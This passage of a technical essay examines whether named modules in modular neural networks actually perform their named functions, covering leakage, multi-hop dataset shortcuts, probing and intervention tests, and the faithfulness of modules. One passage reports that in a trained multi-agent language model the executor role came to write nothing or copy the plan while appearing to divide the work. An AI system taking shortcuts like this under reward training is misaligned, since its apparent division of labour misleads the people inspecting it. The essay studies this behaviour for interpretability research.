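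ReasonFormer passes several hundred unlabeled numbers per token (H₀) from its representation module to its reasoning modules. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines a concept's representation as leaking information about the task if it reveals more about the correct answer than the concept's true value does. This is written I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's representation of it, Y is the correct answer, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. ReasonFormer has no C, because nobody has specified what a pure "understanding of the question" should contain, so nobody can say how much of H₀ goes beyond it.

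Information about the wording can also reach the reasoning modules, which may then do some of the interpretation of the text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different inputs to a transformer language model produce different hidden states, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from those states. They tested GPT-style models rather than encoders like ReasonFormer's, but nine encoder layers probably also preserve most of the information about the wording.

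Leakage can be avoided. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers shuffle the concept labels, so that they carry no information about the input or the answer, and retrain the model. Any accuracy above chance must then come from leakage. One model in the comparison leaked heavily, while another showed no sign of leakage. A designer who wants to keep representation and reasoning separate could try narrowing the interface, for instance by passing the modules a version of the problem stripped of its everyday content.

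Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. Designers can rarely list every concept that a task needs, and a model limited to the listed ones will be less accurate. On this view, the important test is whether the model responds properly when a person corrects one of its concepts. This is a good defence of leaky models as tools, and it applies to ReasonFormer too, since a representation module that passes on a good guess may well improve the answers. But it doesn't help someone who wants to use the modules' names to infer where the reasoning happened.

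### Multi-step questions that need only one step

ReasonFormer's designers might reply that some questions are too hard for a reading module to answer on its own. HotpotQA and WikiHop, the two multi-hop datasets in their main experiments, are supposed to consist of such questions.

Many of the questions are easier than that. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from HotpotQA that asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. A reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that it used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question describes an animal, so a reader can answer from that paragraph alone.

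Min and colleagues built a model that reads each paragraph alone, so it cannot combine two. It scored 67 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, while the best published systems scored about 70. They also withheld one of the two necessary paragraphs from human readers, whose score fell only from 87 to 82. Of 100 questions that link two paragraphs, they judged that 27 required more than one step. Questions that compare two things were a better test of multi-step reasoning, and the one-paragraph model did little better than chance on the comparisons that clearly needed both facts.

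WikiHop has the same problem. Chen and Durrett trained a model to choose among possible answers without seeing any of the texts, and it was right 59.7 per cent of the time. ReasonFormer scores 67.4 per cent with the texts and its full training data. Chen and Durrett also found that a model scoring each sentence independently could pick out a sentence containing the answer for 66 per cent of WikiHop questions and 57 per cent of HotpotQA questions.

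Current models can skip steps too. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) deleted the evidence for one of the intended steps in HotpotQA questions that DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max had answered correctly. The models' answers became wrong in only 16.6 per cent of cases. Memory must explain some of the answers that stayed correct, since HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia. *GRASP* (2026) reports that a Gemini model does surprisingly well on HotpotQA without any paragraphs. A small T5 has memorised less, but it can still use a shortcut such as picking the only animal in the text.

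A good score on these datasets is therefore poor evidence that a model reasoned in several steps, whatever its architecture. This may also explain an odd result in ReasonFormer's ablations, where repeating the modules barely helped on the two multi-hop datasets. If most of the questions need only one step, two more would add little. Finding the only paragraph about an animal is also close to what the representation module is for, so much of the work on these questions could happen in that module, before the reasoning modules are applied.

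Tao and colleagues also showed how to build better questions. They replaced real names with invented ones so that models could not rely on memory, and for each step they added a complete false trail leading to a different answer. On questions rebuilt this way from another dataset, MuSiQue, deleting the evidence for a step made the models lose the correct answer 94 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent.

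### Tests for separate work

The most direct test is to read the answer from H₀, before any reasoning module has run. A researcher would freeze the whole trained model, train a small classifier to pick the right option from H₀ alone, and then do the same with the hidden states after each of the three steps. If the reasoning modules do the reasoning, accuracy should be close to chance on H₀ and rise over the three steps. If the classifier is nearly as accurate on H₀ as the finished model, the representation module has done most of the reasoning.

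Well before ReasonFormer, *DeeBERT* (2020) described a version of BERT with a classifier attached to every layer to save time on easy inputs. The quality of the answers rose fairly steadily from the bottom layer to the top, with no obvious layer where reading ended and reasoning began.

In larger models the result depends on the type of question. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, trained a simple classifier at each layer of three ordinary models to identify the correct option before the model wrote anything. On SciQ, a set of science questions that mostly test recall, the classifier could identify the answer in the middle and later layers. On logic and mathematics questions, it scored about the same as always choosing the most common answer in two of the models, and moderately better in the third. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge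 and Reasoning in LLMs*, likewise conclude that ordinary models keep knowledge mainly in their lower layers and reason in their higher ones.

If T5 is similar, ReasonFormer's split may be roughly right for logic but wrong for facts. Its facts module sits on top of nine layers taken from T5, and those layers may already hold much of the factual information stored in T5. To the extent that the split is right, an ordinary model would have the same split.

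If a classifier fails to read the answer from H₀, the answer may still be there, because the classifier may be too simple to find it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large models while the models were still writing their reasoning. Classifiers that used the hidden state of a single token did little better than chance, while ones that used all the tokens so far often succeeded early, especially on easy questions. A classifier can also be so powerful that it solves the problem itself. One check is to train the same classifier on the first layer's output, where it should fail.

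A model may not use an answer that can be read from its hidden states. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count objects in images. In their last layers, the count was easy to read from the hidden states for the objects, but replacing those states had little effect on the output. In the middle layers, the count was hard to read, but replacing the states changed the output. So a researcher who found the answer in H₀ would also have to alter it there to test whether the model uses it, for example by shifting the hidden states until the classifier picked another option. If ReasonFormer's final answer changed to match, its modules would be passing on a conclusion already present in H₀; otherwise, they would be computing the answer themselves.

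For questions with several steps, the intermediate result is as informative as the answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies this idea to a model that reasons in hidden states instead of words. On a two-step arithmetic problem, a simple classifier could read the result of the first step from those states before the model gave its answer. In ReasonFormer, the intermediate result would be the word "bonobo". If the modules reason step by step, "bonobo" should be missing from H₀ and appear after an early step, and "pygmy chimpanzee" should appear later. The question's paragraphs would need to mention several animals, because otherwise the model could answer without identifying the bonobo.

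## Whether a module does what its name says

A simple way to check whether a module does its job is to compare its output with what a person would expect from its name. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) did this in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, for models whose modules produce results a person can check. They call a model module-wise faithful if each module's output is close to what a person would expect. For instance, a module called "find dogs" should pick out all the dogs in a picture and nothing else.

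### Questions as small programs

Subramanian and colleagues studied neural module networks, which turn a question or statement into a short program and run it on an image or a text. Most of the program's instructions are small trained networks. Berlot-Attwell (2021) explains in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* that the first version used fixed grammatical rules to generate the programs, while later versions used another trained network.

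For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The program is easiest to read from the inside out. Suppose the picture shows a black dog and a brown one. An object detector has already drawn 36 boxes around things in it. "Find" gives each box a probability of containing a dog, which should be near 1 for the two dogs and near 0 for everything else. "Filter" then lowers the probability for the brown dog. The two "count" modules turn these lists of probabilities into the numbers 2 and 1, and "equal" compares them and returns "false".

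In one such example, a basic network correctly answered "false" even though "find" had missed one of the dogs. Subramanian and colleagues explain that "find" had merged two steps, locating the dogs and selecting the black ones. But if "find" had returned only the black dog and "count" had simply counted, both counts would have been 1 and the answer would have been "true", so a later module had apparently compensated for the mistake.

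### Right answers from the wrong steps

To measure how common this is, Subramanian and colleagues used a dataset in which each example pairs two photographs with a sentence that is true or false of them. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes each module should select. The researchers gave every network the correct program, so errors in the program could not cause a mismatch.

They scored each network by precision (the share of the boxes it selected that were right) and recall (the share of the right boxes that it selected), and combined the two:

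F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The highest possible score was 0.89 rather than 1 because the detector's boxes did not always fit the objects. The table compares several networks with LXMERT, the undivided model they are based on.

| Model | Accuracy (per cent) | Faithfulness (F₁) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, no modules | 71.7 | – |
| Flexible count module | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Count module that only adds | 68.4 | 0.28 |
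| Count module that also handles overlaps | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, with decontextualised words | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| The same, with pre-trained modules | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| The same, with both | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The most accurate modular network was the least faithful. It was nearly as accurate as the non-modular model, and its program seemed to show clearly how it reached its answers, but its modules mostly did not select the things the program named.

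The exact figures depend on the scoring method. The researchers calculated F₁ for each example and then averaged. When they averaged over individual uses of a module instead, the least faithful network scored 0.39 and the most faithful 0.55, a much smaller gap. When they stopped penalising boxes that partly overlapped the right object, the scores were 0.25 and 0.62. The flexible network was less faithful than the best one by every method, so the ranking of those two is more reliable than the figure of 0.11.

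### How one module takes over another's work

The flexible count module receives a list of probabilities and a numerical description of what is in the boxes, and it has enough trainable weights to learn to recognise dogs from that description. Training corrects the network only when the final answer is wrong, so once "count" can recognise the dogs itself, training does little to improve "find". In one case "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, and "count" still produced the correct number, three.

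When a count module only adds up the boxes' probabilities, training can fix a wrong total only by correcting the modules that supplied them. But this module counts badly. Twenty boxes with a probability of 0.05 each add up to one object that isn't there, and two overlapping boxes around the same dog count as two dogs. The third design learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore unlikely ones. It has fewer than 300 parameters and no access to the description of the boxes.

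A module can also do another module's work when its input words carry information about the rest of the sentence. A word's hidden state depends on the words around it, so the hidden state for "car" in "red car" may also encode that the car is red. The module find[car] can then learn to find only red cars, which leaves filter[red] with nothing to remove. Berlot-Attwell gives a similar example, in which a module that should select everything to the left of a cube selects only the red things there.

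Subramanian and colleagues found a case in which this leak appears to have made a module fail. The module find[llamas] selected none of the llamas in a picture, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and the llamas weren't eating. When the researchers removed the other words before computing the hidden state, so that it reflected only the word "llamas", the module selected the right boxes.

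### What the remedies cost

Using decontextualised words raised the faithfulness score from 0.28 to 0.33 but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Pre-training "find" and "filter" on their own sub-tasks raised the score to 0.36 without lowering accuracy. For this pre-training, Subramanian and colleagues used simple questions from another dataset, such as whether a picture contains any red cars, and labels for the boxes that each module should select. Combining the two methods raised the score to 0.47, about half the possible maximum, with an accuracy of 68.7 per cent, three points below the undivided model.

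The improvement was uneven. The score for "find" rose from 0.31 to 0.52, while "relocate", which moves from one object to a related one (such as from a dog to its tongue), remained at about 0.2. "Relocate" often involves small objects that are hard to draw boxes around, so its low score may partly reflect the difficulty of the test. Faithfulness also varied by object. In the best network, "find" scored 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins, which are much rarer in the data. A module can therefore do what its name says on common inputs but fail to do so on unusual ones, where an inspector might need it most.

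Subramanian and colleagues ran a parallel study on text, with questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage. Here the modules distribute probability over the words of the passage. On 215 questions, the researchers marked the stretches of text, called spans, that each module should have selected, and defined the error as

error = −Σ log(probability given to each correct span)

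A lower error means the modules' outputs are closer to the marked spans. The basic network's error was 11.2, and it fell to 6.5 when the researchers added training signals for the outputs of the two modules that find numbers and dates. The error of the general "find" module also fell, from 13.7 to 7.6, although its output had no direct supervision. Performance on the questions rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7 on a scale that measures word overlap with the correct answer. The added signals came from automatic rules, so people did not have to label every step.

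The choice of modules also affected the error. Without the modules for sorting and comparing, "find" has to pick out the longest touchdown by itself when a question asks about it. The researchers report that the error worsened to 8.4 without these modules, evidently from 6.5. In a network that had to learn its own programs, removing a module that could read an answer straight from the passage lowered the error from 9.5 to 6.9. Performance also fell, from 63.5 to 60.8, because that module had helped with questions the others couldn't handle.

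The evidence is mixed on whether faithful modules make a network better at unfamiliar problems. In the text study, Subramanian and colleagues trained networks on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested them on questions about minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules' outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. In three similar tests with images, which involved longer programs or new combinations of modules, faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. Training a modular network for accuracy alone may not produce faithful modules.

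### Why accuracy cannot reveal the problem

Unfaithful modules pose a problem similar to reasoning shortcuts, in which a system reaches the right answer from wrongly identified concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) covers systems in which a neural network recognises concepts and fixed logical rules turn them into a decision. Suppose a self-driving car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The network can label every pedestrian "red light" and every red light "pedestrian", and the car will still make the right decision every time. More training examples of the same kind would not help, because the correct and swapped labels both fit all of them.

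*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries in the rules and presents a method that searches exhaustively for them and adds constraints to remove them. The method needs explicit rules, so it can't be applied to ReasonFormer, which uses a trained decoder to turn the modules' output into an answer.

Current language models can develop a similar problem when they divide a task between two roles. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a system in which one role plans a solution and the other carries out the steps. Both roles use the same weights with different instructions, and training rewards only the final answer. After training, the second role often wrote nothing or copied the plan, while the planner did nearly all the reasoning. The researchers confirmed this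 by blocking the model's attention to one role's text and measuring how much the next step changed.

Training had also lowered the score on a set of mathematics problems from 75.0 to 74.4. A revised method, which rewarded steps that influenced later ones, raised it to 78.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem partly to a formula in the original training method that favoured shorter exchanges, so the case differs somewhat from that of a count module that learns to find dogs. But the result was similar, because the names of the roles no longer described how the work was divided.

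### Whether training finds the intended division

Subramanian and colleagues supplied the correct program, which specified when each module ran. Most modular models have to learn this. Mittal and colleagues showed how that learning can go wrong, using artificial problems in which each formula should have its own module.

Mittal and colleagues use the term collapse for modules that share the work unevenly, and measure the worst case as

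collapse = 1 − R × (share of the work done by the least-used module)

where R is the number of formulas and also the number of modules. With four modules, the value is 0 if each does a quarter of the work and 1 if one of them never runs. In one of their examples, the third of four modules never ran and the fourth handled two formulas. Collapse got worse as the number of formulas rose from 2 to 32, and so did the match between modules and formulas. The networks trained on a fresh example at every step, so a shortage of data can't explain this. Letting the router read only the code for the formula, and not the numbers, helped a little.

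These measures show which module is active, not what it computes. In Mittal and colleagues' networks, knowing which module is active is nearly enough to tell what it computes, because the modules work side by side and the answer is a weighted sum of their outputs. If only one module runs and the answer is right, that module must have applied the right formula. This reasoning fails when modules run in a chain, because a later module can correct or discard an earlier one's output. Subramanian and colleagues' networks could therefore run exactly the right modules in the right order and still score 0.11.

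Separate wiring does not ensure separate functions. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, trained a network with two halves of 100 neurons each. Each half received an image of a different digit, and the network had to report one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. In principle, each half could recognise its own digit and send the other half only whether it was odd. By two of three measures, the halves specialised noticeably only when the network had fewer than one per cent of the possible connections between them. The third rose more gradually but also stayed low until most of the connections were gone.

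Modules are more likely to match their intended functions if they never receive the information needed for anything else. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks to apply four different functions to four separate numbers. Networks trained in the ordinary way mixed the numbers and later separated them again. Adding noise that grew with each neuron's activity led the networks to keep the numbers apart, but the data this required grew exponentially with the number of functions. Networks built with separate channels from the start performed well on data far outside their training range. In ReasonFormer, every module receives the hidden states for the whole question, so none is restricted in this way.

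### What this means for skill pre-training

The improvement from 0.28 to 0.36 supports training a module on its own skill before combining it with others. The gain persisted through later training on a task where only the final answer counted, as in ReasonFormer's fine-tuning. But the pre-trained modules were still far from doing what their names describe.

ReasonFormer's pre-training also supervises its modules less directly. Its skill-routing loss teaches the router which module to use for a logic example, much as a correct program determines when "find" runs, but it doesn't specify what the logic module should output. Subramanian and colleagues labelled the boxes that "find" and "filter" should select. Zhong and colleagues used examples with labels only for the decoder's final text, which can be right even if another part of the model supplies the logic.

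ReasonFormer has an advantage here because each pre-training example exercises a single named skill. The logic module therefore has little opportunity during pre-training to take over the named-entity module's work, the way "count" took over the work of "find". That could happen during fine-tuning, when the modules first have to work together on the same question.

A module that has learned its skill well may still fail to perform it when combined with others. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes small trained blocks that each make a frozen language model perform one operation, such as shifting a row of digits to the left. Most worked almost perfectly alone, but when the model had to apply two in a single pass, average accuracy was at most 7.6 per cent.

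The safest way to make a module match its name is to limit what it can do. For example, a module that can only add can't recognise dogs. Berlot-Attwell describes a system that goes further by using mostly hand-written operations, which always do what they are supposed to. Such modules are hard to extend to new kinds of problem. ReasonFormer's modules, by contrast, have three full transformer layers each, which makes them adaptable but gives a person little reason to trust their names without a test.

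### Modules that pass on hidden states

Subramanian and colleagues' test can't be applied directly to ReasonFormer. A person can draw a box around a dog, but nobody can write down the hidden states that a logic module should produce. It isn't clear what information those states should contain. For the question "What causes car accidents?", the facts module might reasonably supply facts about alcohol, ice or mobile phones. The model also adds the outputs of all active modules together before passing them on, so a correct result at the next stage could come from any of them.

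A researcher could train a small network to translate a module's hidden states into something readable, but like an overly powerful classifier, that network might solve the module's task itself. Béna and Goodman ran into this problem when they tested whether each half of their network recognised its own digit. A newly trained output layer could identify the digit very accurately even when the rest of the half had random weights, because the hidden states still contained so much of the original image. To get a meaningful result, they had to pass the information through just five neurons first.

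The Hierarchical Reasoning Model solves puzzles rather than processing language. It has two modules that pass on hidden states, a high-level one meant for slow, abstract planning and a low-level one meant for fast, detailed steps. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports that the two modules' hidden states differ in a way that resembles differences between brain regions. The paper did not test by intervention whether this difference matters to the model's success.

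Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the high-level module and expanded the low-level one from four layers to eight. The new version performed about as well and took less than half the time to run. So the model does not need a separate planner to perform well, though the two modules in the original version could still have had the roles their names suggest.

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) tested those roles by changing each module's hidden states while the model worked. On Sudoku, the high-level module held the developing solution. Freezing its state early on lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, while doing the same to the low-level module made almost no difference. On mazes, the developing route was mainly in the low-level module. Replacing that module's state with one from a different maze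 lowered the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 points at most stages. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step, when the model produced its answer.

Only the interventions showed which module the model was relying on. Small classifiers trained on the hidden states detected broken Sudoku rules about equally well from both modules, with around 88 per cent accuracy, and could also distinguish valid maze routes from invalid ones using either module. Planning a whole route through a maze sounds like work for the high-level module, so someone going by the names would have looked for it in the wrong module.

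## Whether a module can be examined on its own

Rodrigues and Kang could only find out what the two modules of a puzzle-solving network did by altering each one while the whole network ran. Modular design is appealing partly because researchers might instead be able to take a module out and study it alone. They might hope to do at least three things with it.

Engineers might examine a module on its own in three ways. They can run it alone, giving it test inputs and recording the outputs. They can try to explain how it turns inputs into outputs without studying the other modules. Or they can use its behaviour in isolation to predict what it will do in the full model. A pocket calculator allows all three, but a trained module may allow only the first. An engineer can run a network thousands of times without being able to explain it, and a module that scores well alone may not perform as well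 in the full model.

How well researchers can examine a module on its own depends largely on what it passes to other modules. ReasonFormer's modules pass hidden states, which people cannot read directly. Other systems combine their modules' next-word probabilities or have the modules exchange ordinary sentences.

### A test that ReasonFormer would allow

A ReasonFormer module can't run alone. It needs hidden states from the representation module below it, and it outputs more hidden states. But all six modules share one decoder, so a researcher could override the router, give the facts module a weight of 1 at all three steps and the other modules 0, and read what the decoder writes.

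Zhong and colleagues report no test of a module on its own. The results of such a test would need careful interpretation, because skill pre-training always pairs a named module with the general module, at about half the weight each. A facts module running alone at full weight would send the decoder a mixture unlike any in that stage of training. If the decoder then wrote nonsense, the facts module might still be good at recalling facts.

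A fairer version would keep the general module at one half and change only its partner. Testing each of the five named modules on unseen examples of each of five skills would give 25 scores. The representation module, the general module and the decoder would stay the same, so differences in the scores for any one skill could come only from the named modules and their adapters. If the modules have specialised, each should do best on its own skill, such as the logic module on logic examples. If all five do about equally well on every skill, their names describe little real difference between them.

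The researcher should run the test before and after fine-tuning, since fine-tuning can change what the modules do. Even a clear result would not show that the facts module stores the facts, because the module might only help the decoder retrieve them from elsewhere in the model.

### EMO and the use of expert subsets

The best evidence that part of a language model can work without the rest comes from EMO, a mixture of experts that Wang and colleagues released in May 2026. EMO has no named skills, and its experts train together. About one billion of its 14 billion parameters are active for each token. Each of its mixture layers has 128 experts, and eight of them process each token.

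In a standard mixture of experts, the router selects experts for each token independently, so a single document may use nearly all of them. EMO's training, which needs no document labels, requires the experts for all tokens in a document to come from the same pool. Wang and colleagues reason that a document usually stays on one subject, so experts that often share a pool should come to specialise in related subjects.

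To form the pool, the router first calculates its usual routing weights for every token, then averages them over the document. The experts with the highest averages make up the pool. The router sets the weights of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest:

new weight of expert *i* = *p*ᵢ / (sum of the old weights of all experts in the pool)

Suppose a layer has four experts whose weights average 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 over a document, and the pool has room for two. The pool then contains the first and second experts. A token with weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 would normally go to the third expert, but it goes to the first two instead, with a weight of 0.5 each.

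Restricting each document to a pool of experts conflicts with the usual load-balancing loss, which spreads tokens evenly across experts. If training calculates that loss over a few documents at a time, it pushes each document's tokens towards many experts. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated it over a much larger batch, so that different documents use different experts but each document's tokens stay within its pool.

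After training, they picked a subset of experts for each subject, such as biology or law. They ran sample questions through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by average routing weight, and kept only the highest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without further training. MMLU is a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU-Pro is a harder version with more options, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

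| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

The full EMO model is about as accurate as a standard mixture of experts with the same architecture and training data. With only a quarter of its experts, EMO loses about 1 point on the exam questions, and with an eighth it loses about 3. The standard model loses about 10 and 15 points. Its score on MMLU with all its experts is 42.4, and guessing would give 25, so a loss of 15 points leaves it barely better than chance.

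The difference also shows in the models' answers. In one GSM8K problem, Harry slept nine hours and James slept two thirds as long, and the model must work out how much longer Harry slept. With only eight experts per layer, EMO correctly answers three hours, while the standard model writes "2005" over and over. On a problem about the yearly cost of four car washes a month at $15 each, EMO with eight experts stops at $60, the cost for one month. With 32 experts, it gets the right answer, $720.

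When Wang and colleagues also kept experts at random, accuracy soon fell to chance as the subsets shrank, so it matters which experts remain. Zhong and colleagues did not run this check on ReasonFormer's modules.

Training modules to work on their own makes a large difference. In shorter trial runs, Wang and colleagues always trained with a pool of 32 experts. The model scored 36.6 on MMLU with 32 experts, but only 33.6 with all 128 and 29.6 with eight. It did worse with more experts, apparently because it had never trained with that many. When the researchers instead drew a random pool size for each document, the scores rose to 37.0, 38.1 and 33.7, respectively. A poor result from running a single ReasonFormer module would therefore be hard to interpret, because the module might do badly only because it wasn't trained to run alone.

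A model can gain part of this independence late in training. Wang and colleagues trained a standard mixture of experts on a trillion tokens and applied the pool rule only to a final 50 billion. With 16 experts per layer, this model lost 6.9 points on MMLU, while EMO lost 2.9.

### What a working subset leaves unexplained

These results show that a small subset of the model can answer questions on a subject almost as well as the full model, but not how it does so. A biology subset might recall facts, draw inferences or eliminate unlikely options, and we couldn't tell which from its score. The subset is still a language model with unlabelled hidden states, so although there is less to study, it is no easier to interpret.

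To form the subset, Wang and colleagues remove only feed-forward experts. They keep the attention layers intact, along with one shared expert per layer that runs for every token. Some of the processing for biology questions may happen in these parts, which every subject uses.

The researcher also has to create a biology module by choosing sample questions, because the model has no fixed one. A single prompt containing a few solved questions was enough to pick a good subset, but including or omitting solved questions could change the subset's quality. On GSM8K, subsets chosen from fewer samples did better. Two researchers could therefore extract different "mathematics modules" from the same model.

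EMO's experts also appear to divide by topic rather than by kind of reasoning. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by which experts processed them, the standard model's groups matched types of words, such as prepositions, while EMO's matched subjects, such as health or US politics. A subset of experts for health presumably has to recall facts, draw inferences and understand questions on its own. EMO is good evidence that training can make parts of a model usable alone, but weak evidence that those parts can be reasoning skills like ReasonFormer's.

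A single expert may still be too large a unit to explain. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looks at individual neurons inside experts and describes "mixed" experts that contain neurons specific to different domains, although each domain's neurons are unusually common in some experts.

In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues removed a 32-expert subset, fine-tuned it alone and put it back in the full model. The full model improved but did not do as well as the subset had by itself. They present this as a preliminary test. If the result is typical, a subset's score on its own predicts the direction of a change in the full model but overstates its size.

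### A module that adjusts another model's probabilities

A language model's output is a score for every token in its vocabulary, which it converts into probabilities for the next token. Two models with the same vocabulary can therefore work together without sharing any hidden states. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoner*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, attach a small reasoning module to a larger model in this way. The larger model, which they call the backbone, is frozen. At each token the system adds the two models' scores, which amounts to multiplying their probabilities and rescaling:

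combined probability ∝ backbone's probability × module's probability

Suppose the backbone gives "300" a probability of 0.6 and "75" a probability of 0.4, while the module gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.12 and 0.32, which rescale to 0.27 and 0.73. The system will probably write "75", although the backbone alone would probably have written "300".

This module is easy to run alone, since it is a complete language model that writes readable text. An inspector can also compare the two sets of probabilities and see every token at which the module changed the backbone's choice. Neither is possible with a ReasonFormer module, at least not without further tools. It is as hard to explain why the module favors "75" as it is to explain any other choice by a language model of its size.

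The module's weights are separate from the backbone's, but the backbone takes part in the module's training. The combined system writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training adjusts the module to make answers with above-average scores more likely. The module learns to improve this particular backbone's answers, so its behaviour on its own is a poor guide to how it behaves with the backbone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of mathematics problems, for a module with 1.5 billion parameters and a backbone with 3 billion.

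| Test | Module alone, untrained | Module alone, trained | Backbone alone | Trained module and backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.7 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 84.5 |
| MATH-500 | 43.0 | 53.9 | 44.2 | 66.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 19.0 | 24.6 | 28.2 |

("Untrained" here means before this extra training. The module starts as an ordinary small language model.)

A module's solo score does not reliably predict how much it will help the backbone. On GSM8K, the module trained with the backbone scored 73.0 alone, slightly below the backbone, yet it raised the backbone's score by 10 points. Kim and colleagues also attached a small DeepSeek reasoning model that had not been trained with the backbone. It scored 71.7 alone, but together with the backbone it reached only 76.4, about a point more than the backbone alone. On MATH-500, the two modules again had similar solo scores, but the DeepSeek model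 helped at least as much as the trained module.

The backbone and the module can even solve a problem together that each gets wrong alone. In one problem, Tanya earns $15 an hour, plus $5 on days when she teaches more than three classes. She teaches four classes over five hours on Monday, and two classes over two hours on Wednesday. The backbone multiplies the hours by the number of classes and answers $365. The module makes the same mistake and then repeats its calculations in a loop. The combined system correctly answers $110.

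Kim and colleagues explain that the module does not have to be a good problem solver. In their theory, its score for a token reflects how much that token improves the chance of a correct final answer, while the backbone supplies general fluency. Testing whether a module can solve problems alone may therefore test something it never does in the full system. A better test is to give it finished answers and see which it rates higher. Kim and colleagues did this with GSM8K, summing the module's log probabilities over each answer. Correct answers got higher totals than wrong ones, and the gap widened with training.

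The module's effect also depends on the model it is attached to. It raised the 3-billion-parameter backbone's average score on five mathematics tests from 33.7 to 42.7, but raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average only from 51.1 to 53.6. Attaching a module from a different model family, with a different vocabulary, cut the backbone's average from 35.6 to 18.3. The system had to translate between the two vocabularies, and the translation was imperfect.

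Two useful modules may also interfere with each other. Kim and colleagues trained one module to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 15 days, and another to predict how long a patient would stay in intensive care. The first raised accuracy on its own task from 39.5 to 52.9 per cent. Adding the second lowered it to 44.9 per cent, although F₁, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, rose by two points. Kim and colleagues could not have found this by testing each module separately.

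### Modules that exchange words

Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020) go further in *Text Modular Networks* and make plain text the interface between modules. In their system, ModularQA, a question writer breaks a hard question into simpler ones and sends each to a reader or a calculator. The reader is a neural network that finds answers in a passage. The calculator is an ordinary computer program that can subtract numbers or dates, subtract a percentage from 100, and compare two values.

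In one example, ModularQA has to work out the number of days from the Sendling Christmas Day Massacre to the Battle of Aidenbach. The question writer first sends the reader a question about the date of the battle, and the reader returns "8 January 1706". It then sends a question about the date of the massacre, and the reader returns "25 December 1705". Finally, it sends both dates to the calculator, which returns 14. The calculator never receives the passage, so the final number can depend only on the text it was sent. In ReasonFormer, by contrast, hidden information can pass between modules.

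A person can run each module alone and judge its answers without special tools. Anyone who knows Python can also read the calculator's code to see how it gets its answers, but the reader module is a large transformer, and its choice of "8 January 1706" is as hard to explain as any other network's output. It may also take shortcuts, such as picking the only date in the passage.

The steps ModularQA writes are usually sensible. Khot and colleagues examined its output on 40 questions. It answered 28 correctly, and they judged its chain of steps valid for 93 per cent of those. They also asked crowdworkers to compare its explanations with those of an earlier system that splits up questions, and the workers found ModularQA's easier to understand in 78 per cent of cases.

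Getting the modules to work together took a lot of effort, even though they all use English. A reader module can answer some wordings of a question and fail on others that mean the same thing. To train the question writer, Khot and colleagues generated many possible sub-questions, tried them on the reader and the calculator, and kept only those that produced the expected answers. When answering a new question, ModularQA tries many chains of sub-questions and uses another trained network to help pick the best. Without this search, its score on DROP, a dataset of questions that require arithmetic over a passage, falls from 87.9 to 60.2. Khot and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to sub-questions that the question writer scores highest but the intended module can't answer.

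The search also limits what an inspector can learn from the transcript, which shows the selected chain but not why the ranking network ranked it above the others.

### Two sound modules and a wrong answer

Khot and colleagues sorted 30 of ModularQA's errors on DROP by cause. In four of them, the calculator could not process its input, which in one case was the date range "1683-99".

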